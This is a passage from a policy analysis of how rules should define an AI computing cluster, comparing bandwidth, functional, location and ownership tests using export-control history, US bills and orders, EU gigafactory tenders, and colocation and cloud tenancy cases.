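| D from A, B and C | 40,000 Gbit/s | 30,000 | 1.3 Gbit/s |
| A and B from C and D | 400 Gbit/s | 60,000 | 0.007 Gbit/s |

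The other four cuts are all above 1.3 Gbit/s. The trillion-parameter job needs 1,600 Gbit/s between two halls of 30,000 chips, or about 0.053 Gbit/s per chip on one side. With a cutoff of 0.05 Gbit/s, the campus splits only between B and C, and each pair of halls is below the capacity threshold of 10^20 OP/s. If the owner connected B and C with eight 400 Gbit/s links, r would rise to 0.053 and the campus would become a single cluster above the threshold.

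This measure handles several cases that a link-speed cutoff gets wrong. The result is the same whether a chip has one fast port or eight slow ones, and a single cable between two large halls isn't enough to make them count as one cluster. The groups in Meta's Llama 3 cluster, with 57 Gbit/s per chip across the top layer of switches, would count as one cluster by a wide margin.

This test works less well when the two sides are very unequal. A site of 1,000 chips with a 100 Gbit/s connection to a large hall has 0.1 Gbit/s per chip and would pass. But it would have to exchange the same full set of gradients as a site of 30,000 chips, and each exchange would take 160 seconds. The error adds little to the hall's registered capacity, but it could needlessly bring the small site's owner under the rule.

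The calculation also gets harder with more machines. A set of n machines has 2^(n−1) − 1 possible cuts, far too many to check one by one for the 3,750 servers in one hall. Engineers know where the weakest cut lies in a regular network, usually at the most oversubscribed layer of switches. For an irregular network, an official would have to use approximate methods, and an owner near the cutoff could dispute the result.

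Buyers of supercomputers already use such totals. A tender from MGHPCC (2025), a computing center that serves universities in Massachusetts, set a target of 6 TB/s (48,000 Gbit/s) of bisection bandwidth. When a bidder asked whether individual links also had to meet a minimum speed, the center referred the bidder to the benchmark results that the tender required for traffic between AI chips.

### Discounting instead of dividing

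All these tests give a yes-or-no result, so a few extra cables can be enough to make a whole second hall count as part of a cluster. A graded rule would instead count part of the second hall's capacity, depending on how well the network connected it to the first.

American export controls once did this. From August 1991 to April 2006, they rated computers by "composite theoretical performance" (CTP), which gave less credit to processors with slow connections. The formula was

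CTP = TP1 + C2 × TP2 + … + Cn × TPn.

TP is the theoretical performance of one processor in millions of operations per second (Mtops), starting with the fastest. The first processor counted in full. If the processors shared memory, each of the others normally counted at 75%. If only data channels joined them, the coefficient C also depended on the processor's place in the list and on a speed factor k:

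| Position in the list | Coefficient C |
|---|---|
| 2 to 32 | 0.75 × k |
| 33 to 64 | 0.60 × k |
| 65 to 256 | 0.45 × k |
| Above 256 | 0.30 × k |

To find k, an exporter added up the maximum data rates of all the channels connected to that processor, in megabytes per second, and divided by 20. The result could not exceed 1. For a computer with four processors of 40 Mtops each and 20 MB/s of channels per processor, k was 1 and the CTP was 40 + 3 × 0.75 × 40 = 130 Mtops. With 10 MB/s per processor, k was 0.5 and the CTP fell to 85 Mtops. Adding the four processors' ratings would have given 160 Mtops in both cases.

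The formula is now outdated. Its reference speed of 20 MB/s equals 0.16 Gbit/s, and a 400 Gbit/s card carries 2,500 times as much, so k would be 1 for every server in a modern cluster. The rule also waived k for processors 2 to 12 if they were faster than 50 Mtops. It measured only the channels at each processor, so it missed bottlenecks further away, such as a single cable between two halls. A modern version would have to measure the weakest cut and raise the reference speed as hardware improved.

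This graded formula still needed a rule for which processors to add up. Exporters weren't supposed to add up processors joined only by local or wide area networks, or by software. They did have to add up processors that specially designed hardware allowed to work simultaneously.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains why the government abandoned CTP. The main complaint was that CTP ranked computers badly. It treated systems made from cheap, widely available processors much like vector supercomputers, specialized machines that mattered more for national security. It also counted operations on short numbers, which could overstate a computer's scientific performance by up to a factor of two.

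Complexity was part of the case against CTP, although the discount for slow connections was not the main reason for the change. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2004) had to add guidance on applying the formula to computers whose processors could reach some parts of memory faster than others. The bureau's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) states that some calculations required proprietary details of a computer's design, and that experts with those details still had trouble agreeing on the answer.

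Since 1999, people had suggested other formulas, including some that used memory or interconnect bandwidth. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, all the alternatives "raised definitional problems" or needed even more proprietary data than CTP. This is the strongest historical evidence against a graded network measure, but it concerns formulas for individual exported products. A register of large sites would have far fewer cases to assess, and a regulator could demand wiring plans from each owner.

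The replacement, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), ignores connection speed. It adds up the processors' peak rates for 64-bit arithmetic, each weighted by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. According to GAO's *Export Controls and High Performance Computers* (2006), the President told Congress that the new formula was more accurate and easier to calculate. The Bureau of Industry and Security still includes APP in its export-control definitions.

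Dropping the discount left only the yes-or-no boundary, which could produce extreme results. Under the bureau's guide, exporters add up the performance of all servers on a proprietary high-performance network, but not of servers on standard networks such as Ethernet and InfiniBand. In one of the guide's examples, a cluster of four-processor servers on Ethernet has an APP of 0.00624, no matter how many servers it has. A Cray XT3 with 4,096 processors of the same speed on Cray's own network has an APP of about 6.39, above the control level of 0.75.

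That distinction would work poorly for AI clusters. It would count 30,000 H100s connected by InfiniBand in one hall as 3,750 separate servers, but 9,600 TPUs on Google's proprietary network as one computer. Exempting standard networks made sense in 2006 because the purpose was to control specialized machines and leave ordinary ones alone. There is no such reason for a rule about training capacity to favor one technology over another.

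### Asking what the machines can do

A functional test classifies a set of machines by whether they can do a certain job. Executive Order 14141, which President Biden signed in January 2025 and President Trump later revoked, contains one. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), defines a "frontier AI data center" as one that a developer could use to produce, "within a reasonable time frame", a model that roughly matches or surpasses the state of the art, either in performance or in the computing used to develop the model.

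This wording covers any network technology and avoids disputes over how to count ports and switches. The test also scales up as the frontier advances, so no one has to amend a number.

But whether a campus qualifies depends on facts that nobody knows in advance. The order compares a new model with the state of the art "at the time of the AI model's development", so the status of a building that opens in two years depends on what competitors train in the meantime. It is also unclear how long a "reasonable" training time is. If a state-of-the-art model takes 10^26 operations, one hall of the model campus, running at 40% of its peak rate, needs about 97 days to train it. Each hall would qualify alone under a limit of 100 days, but it would take two halls to meet a limit of 90 days. If a state-of-the-art model comes to require 10^27 operations, all four halls together need about 243 days, and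 the campus may stop qualifying without any change to its equipment.

The order also doesn't specify where a site ends. It defines a data center as a facility made up of "one or more" structures, or as a dedicated space within one, so either a hall or a campus could qualify. An official must therefore decide which set of machines to include before testing its ability.

These gaps mattered less in the order than they would in a registration rule. The order used the definition to choose federal land for companies to lease, and it directed the Secretaries of Defense and Energy each to look for at least three suitable sites. Companies that wanted a lease had every reason to explain how capable their data centers would be, while companies that have to register have an incentive not to.

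The functional condition in MIRI's draft applies instead when someone has networked the chips "to perform workloads together". It covers arrangements below the bandwidth cutoff, but it doesn't define a workload, so two sites that answer questions for the same chatbot without exchanging any data about individual answers might or might not qualify. It is also difficult to prove that sites meet the condition. As MIRI notes, the draft already prohibited unregistered sites from training a model together, but the owner of one small site could deny taking part. An inspector would need evidence about software and communications as well as hardware.

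According to the bureau's guide to APP, a rating for export controls must be easy to complete, independent of software, open to government audit and able to give each computer a single number. A test of whether a cluster is "capable of training a frontier model" does not reliably have any of these properties. Better software can suddenly make a slow connection sufficient for that training, without any change to the chips or cables.

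A regulator could hold the software constant by specifying a reference job. For example, two halls could count as one cluster if they could train a trillion-parameter model at 80% or more of the speed they would reach if exchanging gradients took no time. The job could specify 2-byte gradients and 10 seconds of computing per step. If the rule assumes that computing and communication don't overlap, the exchange may take at most 2.5 seconds per step, which requires 6.4 Tbit/s, or 16 links of 400 Gbit/s.

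| Halls | Total bandwidth | Time for one exchange | Speed on the reference job | One cluster? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 800 Tbit/s | 0.02 s | 99.8% | Yes |
| B and C | 0.4 Tbit/s | 40 s | 20% | No |
| C and D | 40 Tbit/s | 0.4 s | 96% | Yes |

An owner could work this out before laying any cable, and an official with the same wiring plan would get the same answer. But the test would no longer keep up with the state of the art automatically, so someone would have to revise the reference job as models grow and software improves. MIRI's draft includes a procedure that could serve as a template. When delay would pose a security risk, the head of its technical body can change the size limit for clusters immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the governing council approves it.

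## Tests of location and common ownership

An official needs a wiring plan to apply a bandwidth test, and usually only the operator has one. Outsiders can check location and ownership more easily, using satellite images, land records and company registers. Epoch AI's database, a US Senate bill and the European Union's rules for subsidized "AI gigafactories" all start from location or control. All three also refer to connections between machines or sites, but none gives a minimum speed.

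### Epoch AI's campus rule

Epoch AI includes a set of AI chips in its database if they are on one continuous campus and the set is large for its time. It does not require a fast network, noting only that operators "sometimes" link the chips with high-bandwidth hardware. Four halls on the same campus with no cable between them could therefore form one entry.

Epoch AI's database includes clusters built after 2024 only if they have at least 1,000 H100-equivalents. Each hall of the model campus has 30 times that many, so all 120,000 chips would appear in the database whether Epoch AI treated the campus as one cluster or four.

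For clusters from 2017 to 2024, the minimum size for inclusion in the database is 1% of the largest cluster known when the new one opened. The boundary of the largest site therefore affects which other sites are included. If a campus like the model one were the largest in the world, the minimum would be 1,200 H100-equivalents with the halls counted together, but only 300 with the halls counted separately. A cluster of 500 H100-equivalents would be included only if the halls were counted separately.

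Epoch AI accounts for the network in a separate field called "Single cluster?". According to its documentation, "Yes" means that a source clearly implies a single system on a continuous campus, joined by a high-bandwidth network, and that no evidence contradicts this. Epoch AI keeps entries with any other value in the database but leaves them out of its standard analysis.

Epoch AI fills in this field from what news articles, press releases, research papers and existing lists imply, and it gives no figure for "high-bandwidth". If the owner of the model campus announced "a 120,000-chip cluster", Epoch AI could enter "Yes" even though a single 400 Gbit/s cable joins halls B and C. The answer would have to change if someone published the wiring plan.

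Epoch AI handles other kinds of doubt in the same way:

- A "Certainty" field rates how likely a cluster is to exist roughly as described. Only "Confirmed" and "Likely" entries enter the standard analysis.
- A "Possible duplicate" field marks an entry that has more than a 20% chance of describing a cluster already listed. This can happen when one announcement covers a hall and another covers the whole campus. Epoch AI marks the entry with less information, so that users can filter it out.
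- When an upgrade changes a cluster substantially, Epoch AI creates a new entry and links it to the old one. Anyone who adds up every entry without following these links will count some chips twice.

A government register could use this structure, listing sites by campus, which officials can check on a map, and recording the network between halls separately. This works best with a low threshold like Epoch AI's. With a threshold of 10^20 OP/s, officials would still have to decide which halls to add up before they could apply it.

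### "Otherwise connected" sites in the Senate bill

The U.S. Senate bill, S. 4214, has a test of use as well as tests of location and control. To meet the location test, the equipment must be on a single site or on "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites".

A data center meets the use test if its operator uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill doesn't define. It also meets the test if it exceeds 20 megawatts and either has liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to one rack. The chips alone in a rack of four eight-chip H100 servers draw up to 22.4 kilowatts. An owner could get below 20 kilowatts by putting fewer air-cooled servers in each rack, but the data center might still qualify as running or developing AI models "at scale".

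The bill doesn't define "connected" either, so it is unclear whether a fiber-optic cable is enough to connect two sites. Arguably it is, because "contiguous" and "adjacent" already cover sites that touch or lie close together, and courts generally try to give every part of a law some effect. "Otherwise connected" should therefore cover sites further apart, and in a bill about AI data centers, a data cable is an obvious way to connect them.

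American air-pollution rules show why a drafter might add the phrase "otherwise connected". The rules combine sources of pollution on "contiguous or adjacent" properties under common control. In 2012, in *Summit Petroleum v. EPA*, a federal appeals court ruled that the government couldn't treat a company's gas wells as adjacent to its processing plant just because the wells and plant worked together. The wells were spread over about 43 square miles. The phrase could have covered the pipelines that joined them to the plant.

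But pipelines are physical links for a physical product, and much of the Senate bill seems written for data centers that each occupy one place. The Secretary of Energy would have to publish quarterly reports on each AI data center, including its noise levels and the results of "fenceline air quality monitoring". These measurements make little sense for a group of sites in different states. The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws that, among other things, let affected communities approve or reject new AI data centers, which also makes sense only if each data center has a location.

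The wording also supports a physical reading. Courts often interpret a catch-all phrase in light of the specific words before it, and "contiguous" and "adjacent" both describe where land lies. The bill's section on exports lists "networking equipment", so the drafters could have mentioned networks in the definition of a data center if they had meant to.

A reading that included any fiber would also be very broad, because it would have no speed cutoff. Every site that a cloud company connects to its own backbone network would belong to one data center. The control test would keep unrelated companies' sites from being counted together, which the Commerce proposal did not do. But even a 5-megawatt site that the company uses only to store email would be part of a data center well over 20 megawatts, and the company couldn't upgrade it during the moratorium.

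The physical reading is therefore more convincing, but it leaves hard cases. Two sites a few kilometers apart might share a private road, a power line or a duct that the owner dug for fiber, and any of these could count as a physical connection. A drafter could remove the doubt by limiting the phrase to neighboring land, or by stating a bandwidth and a maximum distance.

### A ban that applies to the AI system

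*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill of that name, uses a system's abilities to define what would be banned. Under this definition, an AI system is superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, could easily be modified to do so, or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

The summary doesn't define a data center, cluster or computing site, and it sets no capacity threshold. A ban on a kind of AI system doesn't strictly need such definitions or a threshold, because it applies no matter how many data halls a model is trained in.

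The bill would be harder to enforce because it does not define where a cluster ends. It would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules for it, and people who tried to get around the pause could face up to 20 years in prison. If the agency wanted a register of sites large enough for such development, it would have to decide for itself which machines to count together.

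### Gigafactories with several sites

The European Union uses a multi-site definition to decide who can receive public money. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) defines an AI gigafactory as a large facility that can handle every stage of work on very large AI models, from development to large-scale use.

The European Commission's original proposal didn't provide for gigafactories with several sites. According to the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025), a note on the negotiations, member states added this option to allow "a more distributed architecture", provided that one site was a full-size gigafactory.

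The final regulation requires one consortium to operate all the sites, which must function as "an integrated technical entity" and be joined by "very high speed, high bandwidth networks". It gives no figure for speed or bandwidth.

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking's *Call for Tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) sets the sizes for medium and large gigafactories, each built in two phases, and gives chip counts in H100-equivalents. EuroHPC is an EU body that buys supercomputers and access to them. Bids were due on November 12, 2026.

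| Minimum for a project in one country | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|
| First phase, whole project | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Second phase, at one site | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Second phase, all sites together | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU payment for the first phase, at most | €100 million | €200 million |

The second-phase figures are a little over three times and a little over four times the capacity of JUPITER, the largest existing EuroHPC system for AI. JUPITER's capacity is about 24,000 H100-equivalents, according to the tender.

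A large project can also cross borders. In one of the tender's examples, a site with 75,000 chips in one country and a site with 50,000 in another qualify together. But another passage requires a large project to have at least 100,000 H100-equivalents at a single site, which this project would not meet. The worked example is more specific, which favors the lower figure, but a bidder would have good reason to ask for clarification.

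A bidder can't meet the single-site minimum by linking smaller sites. Ten sites of 12,000 chips have more than enough capacity in total, but they can't qualify, however fast the fiber between them. The minimum will get easier to meet as chips improve. On the tender's index, which combines performance in several number formats with memory speed, a 72-chip Rubin rack counts as about 523 H100s, so 144 racks would meet the minimum.

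### Different totals for the same project

EuroHPC also awards points for size, but for this score it counts only publicly funded sites that are full-size gigafactories. In the tender's example, a project has sites of 100,000, 150,000 and 20,000 chips. EuroHPC counts the two larger sites, a total of 250,000 chips, and ignores the third. Leaving out the third site wouldn't change this project's second-phase score, because points stop increasing at 200,000 chips.

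It could matter a great deal for a smaller project. For a large gigafactory with A chips in its second phase, from 100,000 to 200,000, the score is

points = 0.0002 × A − 15.

Suppose a consortium has a site with 100,000 chips and wants to add 50,000 more. Adding them at the same site would bring the total to 150,000 and raise the score from 5 points to 15. The score would stay at 5 if the new chips were at a separate site, because they wouldn't count. The project with 75,000 chips at one site and 50,000 at another is worse off. Its combined 125,000 chips are enough to enter the competition, but only 75,000 count toward its score, which is below the range of the formula.

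Funding is decided separately and depends on which countries the sites are in. If all the sites are in one country, the EU buys computing time only at the largest. If they are in several countries, it can buy time at one site in each. In that case, a smaller site can receive money if "very high-speed fibre networks" link it closely to a full-size site in another country. EuroHPC divides the payment among the sites in proportion to their chip counts, so a first-phase project with sites of 40,000 and 10,000 chips would receive up to €160 million for the larger site and €40 million for the smaller.

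The only bandwidth figure in the award criteria, "around 5–10 Tbps" (terabits per second), is for a data center's external connection for data access, not a minimum for links between sites. By the formula in the previous section, two sites with a combined 125,000 H100-equivalents would need a link of about 3.3 Tbit/s to train the trillion-parameter model together, assuming the same number of tokens per step. An external connection of 5 Tbit/s could carry that traffic if it carried little else.

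But the smaller site doesn't have to take part in training. The tender lists backup, balancing work between sites and specialized processing as suitable roles. A backup site may only need occasional copies of files, which takes far less bandwidth than exchanging gradients at every step. Two sites can therefore form one gigafactory without being able to train one model together at a reasonable speed.

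The scoring gives bidders little reason to go beyond the minimum. Evaluators judge the network together with the chips and software, under a criterion worth at most 1.6 of the 100 points in the final score, while the number of chips can add 12.5.

### When operators want to be one cluster

An owner with a reporting duty benefits when officials count its halls separately, but a bidder for a gigafactory contract benefits when EuroHPC counts them together. Several sites can reach a size that none of them reaches alone. They also have a higher limit on EU payments, which can't exceed 17% of the cost of a project's computing equipment, because EuroHPC adds up that cost across all the sites. A large project needs about €1.2 billion of equipment to receive the full €200 million in the first phase.

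Vague wording therefore affects bids and reporting requirements differently. A bidder has to convince evaluators that its sites form one system, so it has good reason to provide network diagrams and bandwidth figures. If the evidence is weak, EuroHPC can give the bid a low score or reject it. An owner who wants to avoid reporting, however, can interpret "connected" narrowly and send nothing.

The two kinds of rule therefore need opposite safeguards. The EU's single-site minimum stops bidders from assembling a gigafactory out of many small sites. A reporting rule instead needs a safeguard against splitting, such as the Senate bill's common-control test, which stops a company from avoiding the threshold by placing each hall in a separate subsidiary.

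Both kinds of rule could apply to the same company. If it described its halls as "an integrated technical entity" to win a contract, it would have trouble convincing a regulator that they were unrelated.

### What counts as common control

The tests also differ on who has to own the machines. Epoch AI has no ownership condition. It records the hardware's owner, which can be several companies in a joint venture, and lists the main users separately.

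The Senate bill requires common ownership, operation or control, but doesn't define control. The EuroHPC tender defines it as the ability to exercise decisive influence, whether through majority ownership, veto rights, board seats, or commercial or financial ties. The tender uses this definition to keep the lead company of each project under European control. With a definition this broad, a regulator could count halls together when they formally belonged to different companies but depended on one customer or lender.

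The EU doesn't require common control of the whole gigafactory. Independent companies can form a consortium by signing an agreement.

Suppose four unrelated companies each own and run one hall of the model campus and agree to train a model together. The Senate bill would treat the halls as four data centers, while the EU could treat them as one project. For a register of training capacity, the EU's approach is more useful here because the agreement shows the companies plan to combine their machines. But it works only if someone discloses the agreement. Ownership is also harder to determine in shared buildings, where the landlord and the tenants may each own part of the equipment.

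### The model campus, together and 5 kilometers apart

Now suppose one company owns all four halls but builds them in a line, each on its own land and 5 kilometers from the next. The bandwidth between the halls stays the same, but NVIDIA's 800 Gbit/s transceivers reach only 2 kilometers, so the company replaces the 1,000 links between A and B with 2,000 links of 400 Gbit/s. For the EU test, assume all the halls are in one member state and the figures describe the finished project.

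| Test | Halls on one campus | Halls 5 km apart | Role of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, inclusion | One entry of 120,000 chips | Four entries of 30,000 | None |
| Epoch AI, "Single cluster?" | "Yes" if a source clearly implies one fast network | "Yes" possible for each hall, but not for all four together | Required, with no minimum speed |
| Senate bill, if "connected" means physically | One data center, at least 84 MW | Four data centers, at least 21 MW each | None |
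| Senate bill, if fiber counts | One data center, at least 84 MW | One data center, at least 84 MW | Joins the sites at any speed |
| EU tender, large gigafactory | Meets the size minimum | Fails, because no site has 75,000 chips | Required between sites, with no minimum speed |

The result for Epoch AI assumes that 5 kilometers is a "significant physical separation". Neither Epoch AI nor the EU rules give a distance. The regulation refers to "more than one physical location", and the tender refers to "geographically separate" ones. Two halls on opposite sides of a public road could be one site or two under either test.

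The Senate bill covers these halls in every case, so the meaning of "connected" would matter more for smaller ones. If each hall had 10,000 chips, the chips would draw 7 megawatts, and the whole hall would draw 14 if its other equipment used as much power as the chips. With the halls 5 kilometers apart, each would be below the 20-megawatt limit under the physical reading, but the four together would be above it if fiber counted as a connection. The owner's freedom to build could then depend on how the undefined word "connected" was read, unless the "at scale" alternative applied.

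Moving the halls apart has almost no effect on what they can do. Five kilometers of fiber adds only 25 microseconds of delay each way, and the bandwidth is unchanged. But if a reporting rule used Epoch AI's campus boundary with a threshold of 10^20 OP/s, the largest cluster would fall from 1.19 × 10^20 to 2.97 × 10^19 OP/s, and the owner would no longer have to report anything.

The owner could benefit from both kinds of rule by keeping halls A, B and C on one campus and building only hall D 5 kilometers away. The main site would have 90,000 chips and the whole project 120,000, enough to meet the EU's minimum size for a large gigafactory under the 75,000-chip rule. Under the campus-based reporting rule, the largest cluster would have a capacity of 8.91 × 10^19 OP/s, just below the threshold.

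## Colocation tenants and shared cloud clusters

One company can own a building, another the chips inside it, and a third can rent those chips to train a model. A rule for such a site must specify whose machines to add together and which company must report the total.

### Landlords, tenants and meet-me rooms

In a colocation facility, the landlord provides the space, power, cooling and security, and controls where cables run through the building. Tenants rent racks, fenced areas called cages, or whole data halls. They bring their own computers and build their own networks inside that space.

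Most facilities also have a meet-me room, where tenants and telecom carriers bring their fiber to shared panels. A cross-connect is a cable that joins two parties, either in this room or directly between their cages. Iron Mountain's *Cross Connects* lists carriers, cloud companies and other tenants among the parties a customer can reach this way.

Equinix's *Cross Connect* describes cables within one building, between buildings up to about 10 kilometers apart, and to another company's meet-me room. Equinix also sells a version that links a single customer's equipment in separate parts of a building. Digital Realty, another large landlord, sells different products for connections within a building, a campus and a metropolitan area.

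### Cross-connect speeds

Equinix doesn't list a speed for its cross-connects. The speed depends on the transceivers that the tenants attach to the fiber. Since March 2024, customers have been able to order only single-mode fiber. In NVIDIA's 2-kilometer design, each strand of that fiber carries 400 Gbit/s, so a cross-connect with one strand in each direction can run at 400 Gbit/s. Two tenants who started with 100 Gbit/s transceivers could quadruple the speed by replacing them and keeping the same cable.

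Services that include a port on someone else's equipment have listed speeds. Equinix's *Service Types* lists a maximum of 100 Gbit/s for a service between its buildings in the same city. Community IX, an exchange where networks swap internet traffic, sells 400 Gbit/s ports for $12,500 a year. Tenants at three CoreSite campuses can buy 400 Gbit/s connections to AWS, according to Converge Digest's *CoreSite expands 400G cloud interconnect with AWS in Chicago*.

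These prices are trivial for a company with a hall full of AI chips. Under a literal cutoff of 300 Gbit/s, all members of the same exchange with 400 Gbit/s ports count as connected to each other, whether or not they are colocation tenants.

The single-site condition in Executive Order 14110 would not have prevented two colocation tenants' machines from counting as one cluster, because the machines are already in the same building. A 400 Gbit/s cross-connect between them would also have met the network condition, even if the tenants used it only to exchange email.

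When the European Union first collected figures on European data centers, few were big enough for this to matter at a threshold of 10^20 OP/s. *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability*, a 2025 study for the European Commission by AIT, Borderstep and EY, analyzes reports from 770 data centers, mostly for 2023. Only 55 had more than 10 megawatts of installed computing equipment, while the H100s needed to reach the threshold draw up to 71 megawatts. But new AI sites are much larger, and a lower threshold would be easier to cross by accident.

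### Four tenancy cases

The table shows four common arrangements on the model campus, which has 30,000 H100s in each hall. The connection test has a cutoff of 300 Gbit/s per link, and the ownership test groups chips with the same owner. The functional test uses the reference job described earlier, so two halls count as one cluster if they can train a trillion-parameter model together at 80% or more of full speed.

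| Arrangement | Connection test | Ownership test | Functional test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four unrelated tenants, with one 400 Gbit/s cross-connect from each hall to the next | One cluster | Four clusters | Four clusters |
| One tenant in all four halls, with 24 such links from each hall to the next | One cluster | One cluster | One cluster |
| One customer with a hall from each of four landlords, and the same 24 links | One cluster | One cluster | One cluster |
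| One cloud company's chips on one fast network, shared by 200 customers | One cluster | One cluster | One cluster, or 200 if software barriers count |

Wherever the table gives one cluster, its capacity is 1.19 × 10^20 OP/s, which is above the threshold.

The clearest case of a wrong merger is treating the halls of four unrelated tenants as one cluster. Two halls joined by a single 400 Gbit/s link, like halls B and C earlier, would run the reference job at only 20% of full speed. The link-speed cutoff still merges them, and no tenant would know enough about the other halls to fill in the combined report.

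The tenants could change this result quickly. Three more cross-connects would raise the total between two halls to 1.6 Tbit/s, the minimum for the trillion-parameter job if the software runs the whole exchange at the same time as the computation. Equinix's standard commitment is to install up to three within 24 hours. Under an ownership test, there would still be four clusters even after the tenants had connected their halls and agreed to share a training run.

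When one tenant rents all four halls, the three tests agree. Equinix sells same-customer cables in bundles of at least 12, with an installation fee but no monthly charge. Twelve links of 400 Gbit/s carry 4.8 Tbit/s, which would let two very large halls run the reference job at 75% of full speed. Two minimum bundles, or 24 links, would raise that to 86%, which is enough to pass.

To buy these bundles, the customer must show Equinix that the equipment at both ends belongs to the same company or its affiliates. Equinix, as the landlord, has therefore already collected some of the evidence that an ownership test needs, and the tenant had a financial reason to provide it. But the rule must refer to the owner of the chips, because a rule that referred to the owner of the building would also merge the four unrelated tenants, who share a landlord.

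With the same chips and bandwidth, a customer with four landlords gets the same results as a customer with one, though the links may take more work to arrange. Equinix's *Fiber Connect* describes leased fiber that runs from a customer's cabinet to another company's meet-me room in a different building. Equinix warns that these routes are generally longer than its campus cables and may need stronger transceivers.

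Each landlord knows about only one hall of 2.97 × 10^19 OP/s, so if the landlords had to report, none would be above the threshold. A single-data-center condition could create the same reporting gap if officials treated each landlord's building as a separate data center.

The customer might also rent chips that four other companies had already installed. Under the ownership test, these chips would count as four clusters, although the customer could train a model on all 120,000 of them. A rule could close this gap by also adding up the chips that one customer has the right to use.

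In the cloud case, one company owns every chip and switch, so the campus is a single cluster under both the connection and ownership tests. Suppose the company divides the chips equally among 200 customers. Each customer has 600 chips with a combined capacity of 5.94 × 10^17 OP/s, less than 1% of the threshold. The cloud company could train a frontier model on the whole campus, but no customer could do so on its own share. The result of the functional test depends on whether the test is applied to what the hardware can do or what the current settings allow.

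### How software keeps customers apart

The 200 customers share switches and cables, but software settings stop them from reaching one another's machines. Engineers call this logical separation.

On Ethernet, a common method is the virtual local area network, or VLAN. A switch marks each packet with a 12-bit number and delivers it only to ports assigned to that number. This allows 4,094 separate networks, which is too few for a large cloud. Many clouds therefore use VXLAN, which wraps each packet inside another one and adds a 24-bit number, enough for about 16.8 million networks.

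In InfiniBand, a central program called the subnet manager gives each port a list of 16-bit partition keys. Fifteen bits identify the partition, and the remaining bit marks the port as a full or limited member. Each data packet carries a key, and the receiving network card discards the packet if the key doesn't match its list. Limited members of a partition can exchange data with full members but not with each other.

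An operator can use this arrangement to share a storage server among customers. The server is a full member and the customers are limited members, so each customer can reach the files but not the other customers. A test that follows chains of connections would still join customer A to customer B through the storage server, even though the keys block every packet between them. To respect the partitions, a rule would have to ignore chains through machines that don't forward data.

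An isolated cloud network, often called a virtual private cloud, gives each customer a private set of addresses. Software on the server or its network card adds the customer's identifier to outgoing packets and rejects packets with a different one. The network looks separate to the customer, although its traffic may cross the same cables as other customers' traffic.

All these barriers depend on tables that an administrator can rewrite remotely, usually in seconds or minutes. Freeing the chips can take much longer, because the cloud company would have to wait for other customers' jobs to finish and their contracts to end, or break the contracts.

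### Physical capability or current settings

There are good reasons to ignore software partitions and count all the chips that the cables connect. A register of training capacity is supposed to show who could train a large model, and the cloud company could do so after changing some settings. Inspectors can also count chips and trace cables, while an operator could set up a partition just before an inspection and remove it afterward.

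Current settings are even less reliable because they can change between reports. The model campus needs only about 24 days to perform 10^26 operations. Under a quarterly reporting rule, the cloud company could report 200 small clusters, remove the partitions the next day, give the whole campus to one customer for a month, and restore the partitions well before the next report, which would also list 200 small clusters.

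The case for counting the settings in use is that the physical total can be more than any one party can use. If the 200 customers have one-year contracts, the cloud company can't lawfully use the chips either. A single entry of 1.19 × 10^20 OP/s also doesn't show whether the largest customer has 600 chips or 100,000, which a government needs to know if it is worried about who is training powerful models.

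A test based on physical capability also has no obvious limit. If a regulator disregards a software barrier because someone could remove it within minutes, it is unclear why a missing cable should count as a barrier when the landlord could install one in a day. By that logic, all the tenants of a colocation facility would form one cluster even with no cross-connects between them.

A better dividing line is whether one company can remove the network barrier alone. A cloud company controls every switch in its cluster, so the rule should count the cluster as a whole. Two colocation tenants each control their own network and can combine their halls only if both agree, so a cable between them shouldn't be enough to count them as one cluster. If they agree to train together, that agreement is a better reason than the cable to count them as one.

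This line would leave some cases unresolved, such as an outside contractor that manages several tenants' networks and has the passwords to all of them. The rule would have to specify whether technical access is enough or whether the contractor must also have a right to use the chips. Requiring that right is safer, since a maintenance company that secretly took over its clients' machines would be committing a crime that a register isn't designed to catch.

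The cloud company's report should still reflect the settings. Next to the physical total, it could state the largest number of connected chips that any one customer had at any time in the reporting period. The month-long training run would then appear in the next report even though the partitions were back in place. An official could check the figure against billing records, which are harder to alter unnoticed than a table in a switch because the customer has a copy.

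### What landlords can learn from tenants

European energy rules offer some evidence on who should report. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report to an EU database every year. In a colocation facility, the landlord must report, even though some of the figures concern the tenants' computers. If a campus contains several data centers, the operator of each one reports separately.

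EUDCA's *Energy Efficiency Directive*, a guide from a European data center trade association, describes 31 data points in the scheme, two of which measure the capacity of servers and storage equipment. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act* (2024) let a landlord collect these figures for equipment that accounts for at least 90% of the power demand of new installations, and estimate the rest. Landlords can collect tenants' figures anonymously. In the first two reporting periods, a landlord that couldn't get enough data only had to state the share of floor area its figures covered.

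Only 770 data centers reported in the first round, which a study by AIT, Borderstep and EY estimates was 35% of the EU total. Several causes were unrelated to tenants, including late national systems and technical faults. But the study also found that many landlords had no direct access to data about their tenants' servers, and that confidentiality clauses often stopped them from sharing what they did know.

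Dietrich (2025) reports in *Remaining EED reporting deficiencies need immediate attention* that several of the largest cloud companies withheld their data from both the EU database and their landlords. They also told landlords not to report on any building where they were the only tenant. One landlord said several clients had rejected contract clauses requiring them to supply the data. Dietrich, who works for the data center research firm Uptime Institute, attributes the refusals partly to fear that the data would be made public, since the Netherlands had posted all its 2024 reporting forms.

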